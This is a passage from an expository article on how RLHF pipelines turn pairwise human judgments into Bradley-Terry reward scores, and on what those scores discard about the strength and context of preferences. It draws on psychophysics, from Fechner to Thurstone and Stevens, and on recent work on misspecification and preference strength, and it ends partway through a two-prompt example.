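# What pairwise preference models discard about the strength and context of human judgments

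## How a rater's choice becomes a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' responses. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a story is engaging. Usually, raters (paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users) read two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these picks to score any response, and developers then train the language model to write responses that score higher.

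The method became widely known through ChatGPT, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). It is now one stage of training among several. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers often use the result of that check as the reward. They still rely on human judgment for much of the rest. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes using both rule-based rewards and a reward model trained on human preference data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes RLHF with newly collected preference data.

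Raters' choices are usually converted into reward scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each choice between two responses provides a single bit of information, and the model can turn these choices into scores on a continuous scale only because it assumes a good deal about how people choose.

### From the screen to the record

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail an early version of the process used at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and asked for help with any text-based task. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation went on from there. The prompt is the worker's message together with the conversation before it.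 Anthropic largely let the workers decide what counted as helpful. Its own researchers labelled a sample and agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

The workers recorded both their choice and its strength on an eight-step scale, which ran from one response being much better to the other being much better, with no middle step for a tie. Lambert reproduces the scale in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook. Bai and colleagues then discarded every comparison at the weakest strength and treated the others as binary and of equal weight. The reward model received a list of triples, each containing a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. A strong preference therefore produced the same record as a moderate one. The triple also omits the order of the responses on the screen, the time the worker took, and who the worker was.

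Records of this kind are ordinal data, which give only order. In cardinal data, the sizes of differences also have meaning. For example, a temperature rise of ten degrees is twice a rise of five. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field, counts ratings from 1 to 5 as cardinal. But they fit the definition above only if the step from 1 to 2 means as much to the rater as the step from 4 to 5, and printing the numbers at equal distances does not ensure that.

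### The formula and the loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a hidden positive strength $p$. The probability that a rater picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Writing each strength as an exponential, $p = e^{r}$, turns the share into a function of a difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

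Here $r$ is the reward score, $r_A - r_B$ is the reward gap, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, though several other S-shaped curves could also work. When the gap is zero, the probability is one half.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response together. Training adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising this loss, averaged over all the triples:

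$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

This is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats it as a binary logit, a standard model of choice in economics.

| Reward gap | Predicted share picking the higher-scored response | Loss if the rater picks it | Loss if the rater picks the other |
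|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 73 pick A. The average loss is lowest when the predicted share equals the observed share, so the best-fitting gap between the two reward scores is ln(73/27), or about 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the general result that minimising the loss matches predicted win rates to those in the data. If 95 of the 100 also pick A over a third response, C, the gap between A and C is ln(95/5), or about 3. C therefore scores about 2 points below B, and the model predicts that about 88 of 100 raters would pick B over C, although nobody has compared the two.

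Now let C be a copy of A with one spelling mistake, and let B be a very different answer, which 73 of the raters find far worse than A and 27 find far better. Nearly all the raters notice the mistake and choose A over C, though few mind it much. The reward gap between A and C is therefore three times the gap between A and B, even though most raters see a much bigger difference between A and B. The prediction that raters prefer B to C would fail as well, since the 73 who find B far worse than A are unlikely to prefer it to the same text with a typo. The arithmetic is correct. A reward gap measures how reliably raters pick one response over another. Whether it also measures strength of preference, meaning how much better they think that response is, depends on facts about people that the formula assumes.

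Real datasets seldom have 100 judgments of one pair. For a pair with a single judgment, the loss keeps falling no matter how wide the gap grows. The gap is limited in practice because one set of weights must score every pair, and some raters chose the other way on pairs with similar features. Lambert notes that developers also tend to stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. A fitted gap is therefore an estimate pooled over many prompts and raters.

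The scores have no natural zero. Adding the same constant to all of them leaves every predicted choice unchanged, and because raters only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better. Bai and colleagues tested whether the gaps between scores predict raters' choices. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the predictions matched the held-out choices very well. A model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together was slightly underconfident, and calibration got worse among high-scoring responses. These results are good evidence that the scores predict choices, at least among comparisons like those in the dataset, which was already missing the weakest preferences.

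### What raters can record and what pipelines keep

Interfaces differ in how much they let a rater express. Many products have only a thumbs up or down for a single response. ChatGPT has shown some users two responses to choose between. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, also has a button for ties. A five-point scale usually has a tie in the middle, with "better" and "much better" on either side.

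In NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which Lambert names as the largest recent releases of human preference data for open models, raters choose among seven options: slightly better, better and much better in each direction, and "Neither response is valid". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, left out an "equally good" option to discourage raters from avoiding a choice. Three to five people judged each pair. The team took the three judgments closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They discarded the pair if those three judgments were more than two steps apart, which removed 10% of the tasks. A further 22% of the samples had a rounded average of zero, and the team excluded them from training too. A pair can be excluded this way even when two of three raters prefer the same response, because the average rounds to zero if two find the first response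 slightly better and one finds the second slightly better.

Filtering raised agreement among the raters from 0.489 to 0.878, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Some rise was inevitable because the filter removes disagreement by design. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used much the same rules for a set of more than 40,000 pairs, and removed any pair that even one rater had marked as having no valid response.

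Arena uses the formula to rank models rather than to train one, and it has the same problem because the plain Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. Arena counts each tie as both a win and a loss, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). The alternative is to drop ties.

Reducing graded labels to binary ones was still the norm in 2026. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert calls it the most common practice, and in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* says "almost everyone" trains this way. Meta included preference strength in the loss for Llama 2 but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses binary labels. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to 18,891 choices that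 1,819 people made between pairs of explanations, then trained a language model against it. On new texts, people preferred the trained model's explanations to unoptimised ones 62.2% of the time.

Some developers keep more of a rater's judgment than the choice alone. Apple, in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), combined a loss on preferences with grades for single responses. NVIDIA went further and replaced the Bradley-Terry reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. Its training reward falls as these numbers get further from those in the human data, so training still uses the strength of a judgment. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) keeps the same training method. This design makes its own assumption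 about the scale, since an error of one grade lowers the reward by the same amount wherever on the scale it occurs.

So Lambert's generalisation fits what is public, with NVIDIA as the clear exception, but little is public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with all its human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. The leading closed laboratories are even harder to check.

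*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* offers some support for dropping the grades. In its analysis of HelpSteer3, binary labels held most of the information needed to recover the raters' pooled preference, while scores and written comments added only a little. This supports using binary labels to decide which response most raters favour, but leaves open whether the gaps between reward scores are the right size. How much that matters depends on how developers use the reward score.

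### Choosing the best response and training on the average

The simplest use of a reward score is best-of-n selection, in which a model generates several responses to one prompt and the highest-scoring one is kept. Bai and colleagues most often used 16 responses. Only the order of the scores matters, since doubling them or replacing them with ranks would not change which response is kept. A reward model that gets the order right is therefore good enough, even if the gaps between its scores are distorted.

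Reinforcement learning asks more of the score. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to raise the average. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the standard objective, which one can write as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

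The first term is the average score over prompts and over the responses that the model $\pi$ writes to them. The second is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Adding a constant to all the scores on one prompt still makes no difference, because the model's outputs do not affect which prompts it gets, but the size of the gaps between scores matters a great deal. Suppose a change to the weights removes a spelling mistake on one prompt, for a gain of 3, and replaces a response like A with one like B on two other prompts, for a loss of 1 each. The average score rises by a third of a point, so training favours the change. Judged only by which response raters prefer, the model has got worse on two of the three prompts, and those are the two on which raters felt strongly.

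Gaps also matter within a single prompt. At the optimum of the objective, the odds of the model writing A rather than B are the starting odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7; with $\beta = 0.1$, by about 22,000. For this reason, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the trained model. Actual training stops well short of the optimum, and some algorithms reduce the effect of gap size. The original form of Group Relative Policy Optimization rescales the scores on each prompt to a common spread, so prompts with wide gaps no longer outweigh the others, but the relative sizes of gaps on the same prompt still matter.

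Averaging Bradley-Terry scores rather than some other quantity is a convention. Bai and colleagues wrote that there was "no good reason" to use the score directly as the reward, and that they did so for simplicity and because earlier work had. They suspected that penalising bad responses more heavily might be better.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the triples, without a separate reward model. If a model is optimal for some reward, then the reward gap between two responses equals $\beta$ times the change in their log-odds since the start of training. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward difference is now implicit, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* puts it, but DPO still makes the same assumptions about raters.

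Those assumptions are:

- Choice probabilities follow a logistic curve in the reward gap, with the same noise scale (how variable choices are at a given gap) for every pair and every rater.
- The more reliably raters pick a response, the more they prefer it.
- Every comparison worth training on has a winner, so that little of value goes out with the ties.
- One number per response is enough, which rules out A usually beating B, B usually beating C, and C usually beating A.
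- The order on the screen, the other response and the wording of the question leave the scores as they are.
- The rater had a preference before anyone asked.

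## The scale that the Bradley-Terry model assumes

In the Bradley-Terry model, the more evenly raters split between two responses, the smaller the reward gap between them. The idea of measuring a difference by how often people mistake its direction comes from psychophysics, which began in the nineteenth century as the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities such as weight and brightness. Psychologists soon argued about whether a scale built this way measures what people feel, and the argument applies to reward scores too.

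### Counting noticeable differences

The German physiologist Ernst Weber asked people to compare weights and the lengths of lines. The smallest difference they could detect, called the just noticeable difference, was a roughly constant fraction of the starting amount. This is Weber's law. If someone can just tell 105 grams from 100, they need about 210 grams to notice a change from 200. People detect small differences only some of the time, so an experimenter picks a percentage, such as 75%, and looks for the weight that people call heavier that often. The size of the just noticeable difference depends partly on this choice. The law is only approximate. *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that animals conform to it on average, with frequent departures in both directions.

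Weber's law describes which weights people can tell apart, and leaves open how heavy any of them feels. Gustav Fechner connected the two in *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860). On the usual account, he assumed that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount to the sensation. Going up from 100 grams in steps of 5%, it takes about 14 steps to reach 200 grams and another 14 to reach 400. If all the steps feel equal, the increase from 200 to 400 grams feels the same as the increase from 100 to 200. The felt difference between two stimuli $a$ and $b$ then depends on the logarithm of their ratio, with a constant $K$ for each kind of stimulus:

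$$D(a,b) = K \log \frac{b}{a}$$

Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, dispute this account. They point out that Fechner gave two derivations, neither of which uses just noticeable differences. Both start from the principle that the felt difference depends only on the ratio of the stimuli, so $D(a,b) = F(b/a)$. Differences along a scale must also add up, so $F(b/a) + F(c/b) = F(c/a)$. Apart from irregular functions, only a logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so $F$ must be logarithmic, as Fechner's law states.

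For Dzhafarov and Colonius, Fechner's lasting idea is more general than the logarithm. At each point $x$ on the physical scale, an experimenter measures how quickly judgments move away from 50-50 as the stimulus increases. This is the sensitivity $H(x)$, and the felt difference is the sum of all the sensitivities between the two stimuli:

$$D(a,b) = \int_a^b H(x)\,dx$$

If sensitivity is inversely proportional to the intensity of the stimulus, the scale is Fechner's logarithm. Other patterns of sensitivity give other curves. In every case, the distance between two stimuli that nobody would confuse is the sum of tiny distances between neighbouring stimuli that people confuse.

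### Thurstone's scale for handwriting

Fechner's method needs a physical quantity to vary, and there is none for the quality of an essay. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone removed this requirement in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the fact that a person shown the same two handwriting samples on different days may choose differently. He concluded that each look at a sample produces a momentary impression of its quality, and that these impressions vary around a most common value. The person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment.

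Thurstone called the spread of the impressions of one sample its discriminal dispersion, $\sigma$. He spaced out the scale so that the impressions follow a normal curve, and treated this as a definition of the scale rather than an assumption about the mind. The distance between two samples with scale values $S_1$ and $S_2$ is then

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

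Here $x_{12}$ is the observed share of choices converted into standard deviations of a normal curve (75% becomes 0.67), and $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions. A generous mood increases $r$ by raising both impressions, while contrast between the samples decreases it by pushing them apart.

The equation has too many unknowns to solve, so Thurstone simplified it in stages. In the simplest version, his Case V, he assumed that all the dispersions are equal and the impressions are uncorrelated. The distance is then 1.41 times $x_{12}$, with the common dispersion as the unit. Thurstone recommended this version for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal dispersions to be more useful. The standard Bradley-Terry model makes the same simplification as Case V but uses a slightly different curve.

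A companion paper, Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), shows that people can choose the better item equally often in two pairs even when the difference in quality is larger in one pair. Thurstone imagined several hundred people judging three samples of handwriting, A, B and C. The standard deviation of their impressions is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. On average, B is better than A by one of A's standard deviations, and C is better than B by one of B's, so the step from B to C is 1.5 times as large as the step from A to B. Yet 71% of the judges pick the better sample in each pair, because the wider spread exactly cancels the larger difference. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices would give both steps the same reward gap, about 0.9.

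Thurstone thought it was safe to assume equal dispersions for lifted weights, where the cylinders look alike and careful experimenters even keep them at the same temperature. Language model responses are much more like pieces of English composition than lifted weights, and for compositions he thought the assumption was unlikely to hold and wanted it checked each time.

He made a further assumption to pool judgments from many people. He wrote that this was reasonable as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". He later applied the method to opinions and, as *The Measurement of Value* recounts, to the relative seriousness of crimes.

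### The same choices from different errors

Thurstone's account is an early random utility model, in which a chooser picks the option whose value plus a random error is highest. A rater picks A over B when $r_A + \varepsilon_A$ is larger than $r_B + \varepsilon_B$, which means that $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ is smaller than the reward gap $r_A - r_B$. The distribution of the errors therefore determines the shape of the curve that links the reward gap to the probability of choosing A.

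If the errors are normal and independent, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, their difference is also normal, and the probability of picking A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Case V. The Bradley-Terry model results if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Write $p = e^{r}$, as before, so that the probability of an impression of A below $x$ is $\exp(-p_A e^{-x})$. To find how often A wins, take each possible impression of A, multiply its density by the probability that B's impression falls below it, and add up the results:

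$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} p_A e^{-x} \exp\big(-(p_A + p_B)e^{-x}\big)\,dx = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Thompson and Singh (1967) proposed a psychological reason for each curve, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) describe in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. They assumed that an overall impression comes from many small stimuli. If the impression is the average of these stimuli, it will be roughly normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of them, it will often follow a Gumbel distribution, which gives Bradley-Terry. On this account, the logistic curve suits a rater who judges a response by its most striking feature, and the normal curve suits one who weighs everything in it.

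The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the model to rate chess players in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from a rule about choice, now called Luce's choice axiom. Under this axiom, the other options have no effect on how often people choose A relative to B. For example, if people choose A from a set of three 50% of the time, and B and C 25% each, then with C removed they should still choose A twice as often as B, or 67% of the time. In general, the chance of choosing an item from a smaller set is its share of the choices that the items in that set received in the larger one. For a set of two, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The axiom often fails in experiments on context.

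Hamilton and colleagues collect many more derivations of the model, from maximum entropy to the rules of sudden-death shoot-outs. They also show that, under some natural conditions, no formula with fewer arithmetic operations would work. These derivations are weaker support for the model than their number suggests, because several restate a single condition in different words and most have nothing to do with how people judge text.

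The even spacing of reward scores depends on an assumption about noise that cannot be tested with choice data, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat reward gaps as cardinal data. Bradley-Terry choice probabilities follow from impressions with Gumbel noise, but also from impressions that are exponentially distributed with mean $p$. Take three responses with reward scores of 0, 1 and 2. Their average impressions are evenly spaced in the Gumbel version, but are 1, 2.7 and 7.4 in the exponential version, so the second step is 2.7 times as large as the first. Choices cannot distinguish the two versions, because taking the logarithm of both impressions never changes which one is higher. The versions differ only in their noise, which has the same spread everywhere in the Gumbel version but grows in proportion to the average in the exponential version, much as in Weber's law.

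### Stevens's objection

The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens thought that counting confusions was the wrong way to measure sensation. He preferred to ask people directly, by having them give numbers in proportion to how bright a light or how loud a tone seemed (magnitude estimation). For quantities such as brightness, loudness and length, he reported, equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations. This implies a power law,

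$$\psi = k I^{a}$$

where $I$ is the physical intensity, $\psi$ the sensation, and $k$ and $a$ are constants for each kind of stimulus. With $a$ below 1, sensation grows more slowly than the stimulus, and with $a$ above 1 it grows faster. For the length of a line, according to RIT's *Stevens' Power Law*, a university teaching page, the exponent is 1.

The two methods can give different scales for lines of 10, 20 and 40 centimetres. If Weber's law holds for length, there are as many just noticeable differences between 10 and 20 centimetres as between 20 and 40, so the two steps are equal on Fechner's scale. On Stevens's scale the second step is twice as large as the first, and most people would probably agree. The Gumbel and exponential versions of Bradley-Terry differ in the same way, because equal steps on one scale are equal ratios on the other.

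Loudness caused a different problem. *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* (2020) recounts that researchers added up the just noticeable differences for two kinds of sound and could not use them to predict how the loudness of each would grow. This failure counts against the whole method of summing sensitivities, because a different formula for the curve would not fix it.

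Dzhafarov and Colonius defend Fechner against critics who accused him of faulty mathematics, arguing that both of his derivations are valid. They also observe that his approach is compatible with a power law. If sensitivity falls more slowly than Weber's law requires, summing it gives a power function of the stimulus, a possibility that Fechner discussed. They add that Fechner's idea, unlike Stevens's, extends to things that vary in many ways at once, such as colours and faces.

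Another reply, from Wagenaar's *Stevens versus Fechner* (1975), is that magnitude estimation is less direct than Stevens supposed, because people have to match one sensation, the brightness of a light, to another, the felt size of a number. Suppose both follow Fechner's law, so that the felt size of a number $N$ is $K_N \log N$ and the felt brightness of a light of intensity $I$ is $K_I \log I$. A person who matches them will give a number proportional to $I^{K_I/K_N}$, which is a power law, so Stevens's data would look the same even if Fechner were right. *On the difficulty to think in ratios* (2021) adds that people find ratios hard to judge, which biases their estimates.

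These replies weaken Stevens's claim to have measured sensation directly, but they do not show that confusions measure it any better. The matching argument weakens both sides, because it means that the same reports fit either law. Researchers can at least check a psychological scale for weights or lines against a physical one, but there is no physical scale for checking a reward score. Anyone who reads a gap of 2 as a preference twice as strong as a gap of 1 accepts Fechner's side of an argument that the evidence has not settled.

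### Multiplying the odds

Part of the assumption can be tested with choices alone. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that A beats B are $p_A/p_B$, and the odds that B beats C are $p_B/p_C$. Multiplying them gives the odds that A beats C:

$$\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} \times \frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)} = \frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)}$$

If A beats B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds, so A should beat C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Thurstone's model instead adds distances on a normal curve. A share of 75% corresponds to a distance of 0.674 standard deviations, so A and C are 1.349 standard deviations apart and A should beat C 91.1% of the time. The table gives the predicted rate of upsets, in which raters pick C over A, for different starting shares.

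| A beats B, and B beats C, each | Upsets predicted by Bradley-Terry | Upsets predicted by Thurstone's Case V |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30.8% | 30.6% |
| 75% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.00016% |

In the first two rows, the models are nearly indistinguishable. Even if we knew the two 75% figures exactly, we would need almost 3,000 judgments of A against C before the difference between 90% and 91.1% reached two standard errors. Hamilton and colleagues likewise report that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. In the last row, Bradley-Terry predicts about one upset in 10,000 judgments, and Thurstone's model predicts fewer than two in a million. These rates differ by a factor of more than sixty, but detecting the difference would take tens of thousands of judgments of one pair. Mistaken clicks would probably hide it anyway. If raters click the wrong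 button once in 200 judgments, no response can win more than 99.5% of the time.

The choice of curve still affects the scores. Suppose raters pick A over B 75% of the time and A over D 99.9% of the time. Both models can reproduce these two shares exactly, but the score gap between A and D is 6.3 times the gap between A and B under Bradley-Terry and 4.6 times under Thurstone's model. Best-of-n selection would be unaffected. In reinforcement learning, however, the curve helps determine how many small losses one large gain can outweigh, and it has this effect where the data provide the least evidence about which curve is right.

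The product rule can be tested when raters have compared every pair among three or more items. Three items have three choice shares but only two independent reward gaps, so one share is left over as a check. Five items have ten shares and four independent gaps, which leaves six checks. But the usual preference dataset has only two responses per prompt, so it cannot be used to test the rule.

### Fitting the model when the rule fails

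Developers fit the model without running this test, and the fitting procedure returns scores whether or not the assumption holds. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what those scores mean when it doesn't. Scores can reproduce the choice probabilities behind the triples only if every response has a positive number $h$ such that, for each pair in the data, the odds of A beating B equal $h_A/h_B$. For three responses all compared with one another, this condition is the product rule. For a prompt with a single pair of responses, suitable numbers always exist unless one response wins every time. With that exception, the model can fit any such prompt on its own, and it becomes restrictive only when one network has to score all the prompts.

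Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees the condition. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, and the score is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that each source produces the response. Some developers make synthetic data in roughly this way, with a strong model writing the "chosen" responses and a weak model the "rejected" ones. The score then measures how much likelier the strong model is to write a given response. The model fits perfectly although nobody has preferred anything, so a good fit is no evidence that reward gaps measure strength of preference.

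The same result suggests that strong dependence between the chosen and rejected responses is a warning sign. When someone produces the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are far from independent, and Pukdee and colleagues advise that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for such data. Dependence doesn't prove the model wrong, though, because independence is sufficient for the model but not necessary. Even when raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and choose between randomly drawn pairs, the chosen and rejected responses will generally be dependent.

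When the condition fails, training finds the nearest set of probabilities that obeys the formula, which mathematicians call a projection onto the Bradley-Terry family. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the usual loss is the same as minimising the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the true choice probabilities and the predicted ones. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. These weights make no difference in the long run if the model is right, but otherwise the scores depend on which comparisons were collected.

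Suppose a prompt has a short answer A, a medium answer B and a long answer C. Three quarters of the raters always pick the shorter of two answers, and the rest always pick the longer. The shorter answer then wins every pair 75% of the time, but the product rule requires A to beat C 90% of the time. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the group is split in the way that Thurstone had to rule out. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for these raters are as follows.

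| Comparisons of A with C, relative to each other pair | Fitted share for A over B | Fitted share for A over C | Reward gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 74% | 89% | 2.05 |
| Equally many | 68% | 82% | 1.51 |
| Ten times as many | 64% | 76% | 1.16 |

The raters are the same in every row, so the sampling plan alone shrinks the gap between A and C by more than 40%. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fit gets every pair wrong, though it matches each answer's total number of wins. Hamilton and colleagues explain that it matches these totals because, once the schedule of comparisons is fixed, the outcomes affect the fitted scores only through them.

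More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices among 16 items, once from a Bradley-Terry model and once from a distorted version with the same best-fitting scores. As the number of triples rose from 128 to about 131,000, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley-Terry model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the distorted version. The scores settled on the same values in both, so checking only whether they had become stable would not have revealed the larger error.

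The choice of comparisons also matters with real data, though the cause is harder to isolate. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions and responses. The model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data agreed with the test labels 74% of the time, while the one trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs agreed 82% of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from subject matter, since the Anthropic data contain many comparisons about safety. The test labels also came from another reward model rather than from people, and agreement with them depends only on the order of the scores, not on their spacing.

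## Whether choice frequencies reveal strength of preference

A wide reward gap can reflect a difference that hardly matters to raters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs. If 99 of 100 raters do, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(99/1), or about 4.6, in each. A language model trained on these scores receives the same increase in reward for correcting the spelling as for removing the dangerous advice.

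Correct spelling could even earn a larger reward gap than accurate advice, because a misspelled word is easy to see, while a wrong dose may look fine to someone without medical training. If only 95 of the 100 raters pick the accurate advice, its reward gap falls to 2.9. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses this kind of error mathematically. When raters attend more closely to some comparisons than to others, a Bradley-Terry fit can even reverse the true ranking, and choice probabilities alone cannot separate reward from attention or from a rater's default leanings. Extra labels are a poor remedy because, at low levels of attention, the information each label gives about reward grows with the square of the attention, so a rater who is half as attentive provides a quarter of the information.

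### The gap divided by the noise

The standard Bradley-Terry formula has no visible noise scale because it sets the noise to 1 for every comparison. With a noise scale $q$ written in, the formula is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{q}\right)$$

With a reward gap of 1 and a noise scale of 1, the probability of choosing the higher-reward response is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. With a gap of 10 and a noise scale of 10, it is also 73%. Even unlimited choices could not distinguish these cases, because multiplying the gap and the noise scale by the same number leaves the probability unchanged. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) makes this point about a model in which every prompt has its own noise scale.

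Thurstone's equation may explain why the spelling pair has so little noise. Two responses that differ in one word make almost the same impression on a rater, so the impressions are highly correlated. If each has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.98, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.2. A gap of 0.4 is enough for about 98% of raters to pick the better response. For two unrelated responses with uncorrelated impressions, the gap must be 2.8 to reach the same 98%, seven times as large.

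Raters' own reports of strength do not show whether more reliable choices come from a larger reward gap or from less noise. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, raters score the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. Khorasani and colleagues set aside one rater's judgment at a time and looked at pairs on which all the other raters agreed. The remaining rater sided with the others 96.35% of the time when their average reported strength was 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 cases when it was higher. Stronger reports therefore predict more reliable choices, but the researchers acknowledge that either explanation would produce this result.

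They also had too few comparisons to estimate a separate noise scale for each prompt, because 22,112 of their 22,756 HelpSteer3 training prompts had only one pair of responses. Instead, they trained a network to predict a relative scale from the prompt and used its predictions with the strength labels in a variant of DPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat one trained with ordinary DPO on 65.3% of 800 prompts. With the same noise scale for every prompt, the win rate against ordinary DPO was 56.6%. The difference suggests that prompts vary in a way that matters for training. It is weaker evidence that they vary in noise in particular, because another reward model judged the responses and the predicted scale may also reflect task difficulty or errors in the models used to fit it.

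### Two developers who agree on every comparison

Whitfill and Slocum prove that missing information about strength can lead a developer to the wrong model. They start from a developer's preferences over whole language models, where a model is a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. There are finitely many prompts and responses, and the preferences satisfy four standard axioms of decision theory:

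- Completeness: the developer can compare any two models.
- Transitivity: a developer who holds model 1 to be at least as good as model 2, and model 2 at least as good as model 3, holds model 1 to be at least as good as model 3.
- Continuity: if model 2 ranks between models 1 and 3, some random mixture of models 1 and 3 is exactly as good as model 2.
- Independence: mixing two models with the same third model, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.

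Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some reward $r(x,y)$ exists such that the developer prefers whichever model $\pi$ has the higher total

$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

To find out which of two responses to a prompt the developer prefers, one compares two models that differ only on that prompt.

The training data are any number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt, each recording without error which response the developer prefers. An algorithm takes these data and a set of feasible models, meaning those that training could produce, and returns one of the models. The theorem is that no algorithm returns the developer's favourite feasible model for every feasible set and every preference that satisfies the axioms.

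The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose one is a request for a bedtime story and the other is a tax question, and that only two models are feasible. Model 1 writes the better story, model 2 gives the better tax answer, and they are otherwise identical. One developer runs a storytelling app and the other runs an accounting service.

| | Gain from the better story | Gain from the better tax answer | Preferred model |
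|---|---|---|---|
| Storytelling developer | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Accounting developer | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

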